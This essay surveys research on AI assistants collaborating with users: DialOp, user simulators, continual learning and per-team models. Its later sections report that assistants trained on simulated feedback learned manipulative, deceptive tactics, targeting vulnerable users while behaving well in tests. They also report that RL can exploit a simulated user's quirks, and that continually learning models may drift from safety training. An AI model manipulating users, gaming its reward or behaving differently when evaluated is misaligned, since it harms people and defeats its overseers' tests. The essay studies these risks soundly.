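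The design prevents players from swapping numbers. In Assignment, each player sees scores on a different scale, so they have to say things like "Alice would be a better choice than Bob for paper 8". In Planning, the user sees verbal descriptions of their preferences. When the assistant proposes a plan, the user also sees its score. The score simulates how people can often judge a plan even if they couldn't have described their ideal one in advance.

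The researchers collected 409 dialogues between people, averaging 13 messages and about eight minutes. Some users volunteered what they wanted, while others waited for the assistant to ask. Some pairs built a plan piece by piece and backtracked when it stopped working.

As in the flight experiment, the researchers gave the players their preferences, which let them score every decision exactly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people often construct their preferences over time, and suggest that an assistant could help by pointing out what to consider.

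### Why GPT-3 did badly

The researchers then replaced the human assistant with a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They gave it one or two human dialogues as examples, and in Planning it could also search the database of places. Thirteen people held a total of 77 dialogues with it. These were longer than the dialogues between people and led to worse decisions, so GPT-3 did worse no matter how heavily length is penalized. The gap in length would probably have been larger if the researchers hadn't told users to accept the best offer they could get when GPT-3 kept repeating similar proposals.

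GPT-3's questions were a large part of the problem. The mix of questions, statements and proposals was much the same as in dialogues between people, but GPT-3 tended to ask things like "Do you have any other preferences?", which left the user to guess what would help. Human assistants asked questions and made proposals that narrowed down the options. GPT-3's successive proposals often added one place at a time without improving the score.

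It also ignored direct requests, invented flights and sometimes agreed to one plan and then proposed another. In Mediation, it sometimes proposed flights after asking only one of the two travellers what they wanted.

GPT-3 had trouble using relevant information as well as getting it, so better questions alone wouldn't have fixed its performance. In another test, Lin and colleagues gave it an entire human dialogue up to the final proposal and asked it to make that proposal. In Planning, it still did substantially worse than the people had, even though they had already asked the questions. In Assignment, it failed however much of the human dialogue it received, because it couldn't combine the scores into a good matching. The researchers suggested giving models tools to calculate the best decision, which would help only with using the information.

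When one copy of GPT-3 played the user and another played the assistant, they did even worse than GPT-3 did with a person. Human users may have been compensating for GPT-3's mistakes by volunteering information and keeping the conversation on track. Testing an assistant with a model as the user can therefore be misleading about how well the assistant will do with people.

### Later tests of collaboration

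GPT-3 is several generations out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Later studies have tested similar skills on more open-ended tasks. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), people and AI agents worked together on travel plans, data analysis and literature reviews. Both could edit shared documents and send messages at any time. Real users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews.

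Collaboration helped less consistently when the users were simulated. It raised the average quality of GPT-4o's completed travel plans from 0.59 to 0.64, but the share of plans it completed within the step limit fell from 87% to 75%. In data analysis, GPT-4o's quality score fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Even with real users, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of cases and poor awareness of the situation in 40%. They tested models from 2024, so current systems may fail less often.

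Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, looked more closely at how much effort collaboration takes from the user. Like DialOp's objective, their measure subtracts a penalty for communication from the quality of the result. The penalty is a weighted token count, in which each token the user writes counts as 1 and each token the AI writes counts as 0.5, since reading is usually faster than writing. They standardise quality and the penalty within each task before subtracting. Among travel-planning sessions with the same top quality rating, the weighted token count ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. Users' ratings of the sessions did not reliably reflect such differences.

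In literature reviews, sessions with more interaction tended to produce better work, while in a data-visualisation task that used the newer GPT-5.1, the better sessions tended to be shorter. In the most productive sessions, the AI asked clarifying questions earlier and users spent less effort correcting it. This fits what human assistants did in DialOp, but it is only a correlation, since users with clearer goals might make it easier for the AI to ask good questions and also need fewer corrections.

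Newer tests also examine whether models ask questions without being told to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) compares models told only to be helpful with the same models told that they may ask questions. It measures whether they ask and how much relevant information they obtain. The second measure matters because GPT-3 asked plenty of questions in DialOp without learning what it needed. The paper also trains a model to ask better questions. In one example, the model finds out what symptom the user wants to treat and who the medicine is for before comparing two drugs.

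Using the information may also be difficult, at least for smaller models. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) compares how models perform on problems posed directly and on the same kinds of problem within a conversation. Mistral Small 24B, an open model, scored 0.99 on questions about directions when they were asked on their own and 0.48 when they came up in a dialogue.

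## Lin's views on simulated users, personal models and alignment

In DialOp, GPT-3 did even worse when another copy of it played the user than when a person did. Two years later, Lin and Tomlin argued in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (2025) that assistants will need to train with simulated users, and that current language models simulate users badly.

Lin and Tomlin's argument starts from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that succeed. RL works well for maths and code because a program can check the result. It is harder to use for tutoring or shopping advice, where success depends on how a person responds. They suggest that some of the hardest problems are "hard to define rather than hard to solve", so a model needs more contact with people to solve them, and more autonomy won't help much.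 Imitating human examples is also limited, because recording people doing week-long jobs is very expensive, and at the frontier of science there may be no similar human work to copy.

The obvious way to get enough practice is to have a second language model play the user, but RL then reinforces whatever works on that model. If some strange prompt makes the simulated user agree to anything, Lin and Tomlin expect RL to find it eventually, even though it would never work on a person.

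### The student, the patient and the shopper

Lin and Tomlin asked a model to play a beginner in linear algebra. The simulated student understood every explanation immediately, corrected the teacher's subtle mistakes and then proved a graduate-level theorem. A tutor trained with this student would get the same reward for a bad explanation as for a good one, so it would have no incentive to learn how to explain things well or find out what a real student has misunderstood.

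Their second example is a patient. Real patients often leave out important information, either deliberately or because they don't know it matters. A simulated patient has all its symptoms listed in its prompt and reports them one after another, so a model playing the doctor never has to learn what to ask. A developer could tell the patient not to mention a symptom until asked, but Lin and Tomlin doubt that hand-written rules like this will scale, and think they are little better than telling the doctor to ask more questions.

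The third is a shopper looking for a first espresso machine that is durable and easy to clean. The simulated shopper accepts any reasonable suggestion. A real buyer might imagine scrubbing the machine every week or contacting support for a spare part, and would look at several alternatives before deciding. An assistant trained with the simulated shopper wouldn't learn to probe what the buyer wants. Telling the simulated shopper to be persistent only makes it stubborn for no reason.

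I think the simulated shopper is the most serious of these problems for Lin's broader approach. Phrasing was informative in the flight experiment because the customers had detailed preferences. The shopper has only a sentence or two in its prompt, so it has very few preferences for an assistant to infer from its phrasing.

Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes similar faults in simulated users, including excessive verbosity, unrealistic knowledge and "unreasonable patience", and warns that agents trained only with such users may fail with real ones.

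### Building a more realistic user

Lin and Tomlin's sequel, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, discusses possible remedies, including better data. Two people who say they know a mathematical method may understand it very differently, but a model trained on short conversations will tend to act like the average person who says they know it. Lin and Tomlin would like records that follow the same people over time, and students' own accounts of what they are thinking as they solve problems.

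Another remedy is to limit what the simulated user can see. People booking a hotel may remember that they want a gym only when they notice one in a listing. A simulator could let the user judge the options offered without seeing the full reward function, as in DialOp's planning task. It could also summarise earlier messages so that the user sometimes forgets a proposal and has to ask for it again.

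The third is to train simulated users to pursue goals of their own. Lin and Tomlin imagine one who wants to spend as little effort as possible, one who is indecisive because other people's wishes also matter, and one who insists on the best option. This is meant to address the problem of the indifferent shopper, but they leave open whether it is worth the added complexity compared with collecting more human data.

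### Simulated users and scalable oversight

Lin's most direct published claim about alignment appears in the first post, in a discussion of memory. A language model can take in a 10,000-line code change at once, but a human reviewer can't. A coding assistant trained with a simulated reviewer that has perfect recall therefore has no incentive to split its work into manageable pieces or explain them in a sensible order. People need that help because, as Lin and Tomlin point out, models will keep making mistakes and will sometimes fail to pursue the user's intended goal.

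They suggest that user simulators could therefore "enable scalable oversight" when a model has to help someone understand a complex output over several exchanges. Scalable oversight means methods that let people check AI work too long or difficult to check unaided. If the simulated reviewer had human limitations, an assistant could learn to present its work in a form people can follow.

Lin and Tomlin make this point in one sentence and report no experiment on it. If the assistant earned reward whenever the reviewer was satisfied, it might learn to sound convincing, which would make oversight worse. Researchers could address this by planting faults in some of the code and rewarding the assistant only when the reviewer accepts sound changes and rejects faulty ones, but this would work only for faults they already know about.

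Lin does not appear to have published a view on catastrophic risk from AI in any talk, interview or post. The impact statement in the Dynalang paper uses standard conference wording and gives little indication of whether Lin is concerned about it.

### Testing simulators against real people

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a general goal and the conversation so far, it predicts what the user would type next. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed help wouldn't supply it. UserLM-8b stayed in the user's role 94% of the time, GPT-4o mini 80%, and the larger GPT-4o only 39%, so a better assistant can be a worse simulated user.

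The researchers then had GPT-4o help simulated users with maths and coding problems. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, which is plausible, but no people took part in this test. UserLM-8b also passed on less of the task information (77% compared with 85%) and added its own requirements much more often. These behaviours may explain some of the drop, and the experiment can't show whether real users share them to the same degree.

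*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users directly with people. In the study, 451 people took the place of the simulated customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The researchers used the results to score 31 simulators on how closely they resembled people, for example in how they answered clarifying questions and reacted to errors. But a simulator could resemble people in these ways and still be a poor training partner.

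In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's training. They trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user, and kept the training method and the models that scored the conversations the same. Three of the simulators were ordinary language models instructed to act as a user. The fourth was trained on real users' messages, as UserLM-8b was. The table shows how the trained assistants did on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, and with a simulated user that wasn't used to train any of them.

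| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Score with the new simulated user (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Prompted model, after a real opening message | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Prompted model with varied personas | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 82.8 |

The untrained assistant scored 61.1 with the new simulated user, so every kind of training helped to some extent.

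The researchers also recruited 283 people to work on blog posts, creative writing or personal statements. Each person talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better response each time. People preferred the assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulated user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained on the prompted user.

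This is good evidence for Lin and Tomlin's central claim. The assistant trained with the prompted user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when scored by that simulated user, yet people didn't prefer the result. Enlarging the prompted simulator made no significant difference. When the simulator trained on human messages was enlarged from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, its assistant's WildBench win rate rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. These results suggest that human data is a good place to start, but they don't show that it is enough.

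The benefit was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing, with no significant difference in maths or coding. This fits the idea that interaction matters most when a problem is hard to define. But the assistants had only 3 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The study also didn't test whether the assistants had learned to teach a confused student or question a reluctant patient. Since varied personas helped too, some of the benefit may come from practising with a wider range of users, whether or not each one is realistic.

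### Models that keep learning

A simulator trained on many people's conversations imitates users in general. Lin's recent work on continual learning is about updating a model with new knowledge over time, which could include knowledge about a particular person or team.

A major obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A model uses the same parameters for many purposes, so training it on something new can damage what it already knows. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, addressed this by changing very few parameters at a time. Their model has a layer with a million memory slots and looks up only a tiny fraction of them for each token. For each new fact, the method gives every slot i a score:

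score(i) = (slot i's share of all lookups for the fact) × log[(|B| + 1) ÷ (n(i) + 1)]

B is a set of |B| = 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and n(i) is the number of those batches that use slot i. The score is high for slots that the model uses often for this fact but rarely for other text. If two slots are equally active for a new fact, but one appears in 9 of the ordinary batches and the other in 900, the first scores about 44 times as high. The second is probably used for something general, such as grammar, so it is better left unchanged. In the main experiment on facts, training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

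Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested its existing knowledge on a separate question set, NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 11% with the new method, compared with 89% when training updated all the parameters and 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters. The new method learned at least as many of the facts.

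Lin and colleagues give "learning a user preference from a single message" as an example of the updates they have in mind, but they tested only factual knowledge. Learning a preference also requires deciding whether a request like "I'd like the JetBlue flight" reflects a lasting taste, and a method for storing information without damaging the rest of the model doesn't address that question.

### A model for each person or team

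According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Lin founded Engram in 2025 with Dan Biderman, Chris Ré and three others. The company trains existing models on an organisation's own information. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lin described training a separate model for each team on the team's documents, its conversations with AI agents and its feedback to them.

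Lin imagines a world where "everybody has their own model", partly because much of what people want a model to learn is private. People also want conflicting things, since one company or person may do a task differently from another. Lin called these needs "misaligned" with the way frontier labs think about training, because the labs want one increasingly capable model for everyone. Lin was describing the labs' priorities, not AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

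Separate models would remove the need to average the preferences of people who disagree. They would also fit the basic assistance game better than a single model for everyone, because that game has only one human. But members of a team also disagree, so a team's model would still need a way to decide whose wishes count. A model that serves its team faithfully could also harm people outside that team.

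The same person may want different things in different settings. In the interview, Lin complained about assistants that recommend bed sheets because "you trained a model on a GPU last week", and said people should be able to keep their work and personal memories separate.

### Preferences that change during a conversation

The basic assistance game and the flight-booking model both treat θ as fixed. In the sequel, Lin and Tomlin recognise that conversations influence what people want. For example, someone might forget that a restaurant's ambience matters to them until an assistant shows them pictures of the interior. Lin and Tomlin hope future assistants will guide people towards "what we actually want".

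It isn't always clear what that is. The pictures may remind the diner of an existing preference, in which case θ stays the same and the diner just knows it better. But an assistant can also create a preference. Suppose it could either find a quiet restaurant that the diner would rate 6 out of 10, or talk up a noisy one until the diner's rating rises from 3 to 9. Judging the assistant by the diner's final preferences rewards it for the sales pitch. Judging it by the initial ones prevents this, but gives it no credit when the diner has learned something useful.

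In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values. They propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For instance, a shopping assistant might have to describe products honestly even if its user would be happier with flattery.

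Lin and Tomlin suggest a more limited reply in their first post, where they say they want simulated users to be "convinced with good reasons". An assistant trained with such users would have to offer evidence to change their minds. This seems a sensible aim, but researchers would have to distinguish good reasons from those that merely persuade, and Lin and Tomlin don't explain how in the post.

### Learning to manipulate users

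More realistic simulated users could also make assistants more manipulative. Real people can be lonely, gullible or easily flattered, and an accurate simulation would include these weaknesses. An assistant rewarded for pleasing simulated users could learn to exploit these weaknesses, and the same tactics would work on real people.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Lin's former adviser Anca Dragan, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so a test with average users could easily miss the manipulation.

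The best reply is to separate the reward from the user's approval. Lin and Tomlin note that the simulated user doesn't have to be the model that scores the conversation. In a coding task, for example, the reward can depend on whether the final program is correct. Suh and colleagues used separate judges with access to the user's underlying goal, which was hidden from the assistant. But judges make mistakes too, and Williams and colleagues found that using language models to filter out bad behaviour during training helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

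This also matters for Engram. Lin said in the podcast interview that the company wants to deploy quickly and learn from "actual feedback in the real world". Real feedback avoids the errors of a simulated user, but it still leaves an incentive to manipulate users if the training rewards approval.

### Drift after testing

Developers usually test a model before releasing it. If the model keeps learning after release, it may stop behaving as it did in those tests. It could forget some of its safety training, or learn from a team's conversations that people like it to skip an inconvenient check. If each person or team had a separate model, developers would also have far more models to test.

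Sparse updates might help by leaving most of the model unchanged, though a small update might still have a large effect on behaviour. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of knowledge and reasoning, on a base model that had not been through alignment training. Their results therefore can't show whether the method preserves a model's honesty or its willingness to refuse dangerous requests.

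Engram uses adapters, which are small sets of trained parameters added to an existing model. If the original parameters stay fixed, developers can restore the earlier model by removing an adapter that causes problems. But to detect those problems, they have to repeat the safety tests as the model learns.

Storing some of what a system learns as written notes could also help, since people can read and correct them. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that training models to use a fixed set of notes raised their accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, and that the benefit lasted when the notes changed. But the models' parameters still determine which notes they read and when they check the original documents, and users can't inspect parameters as easily as notes.
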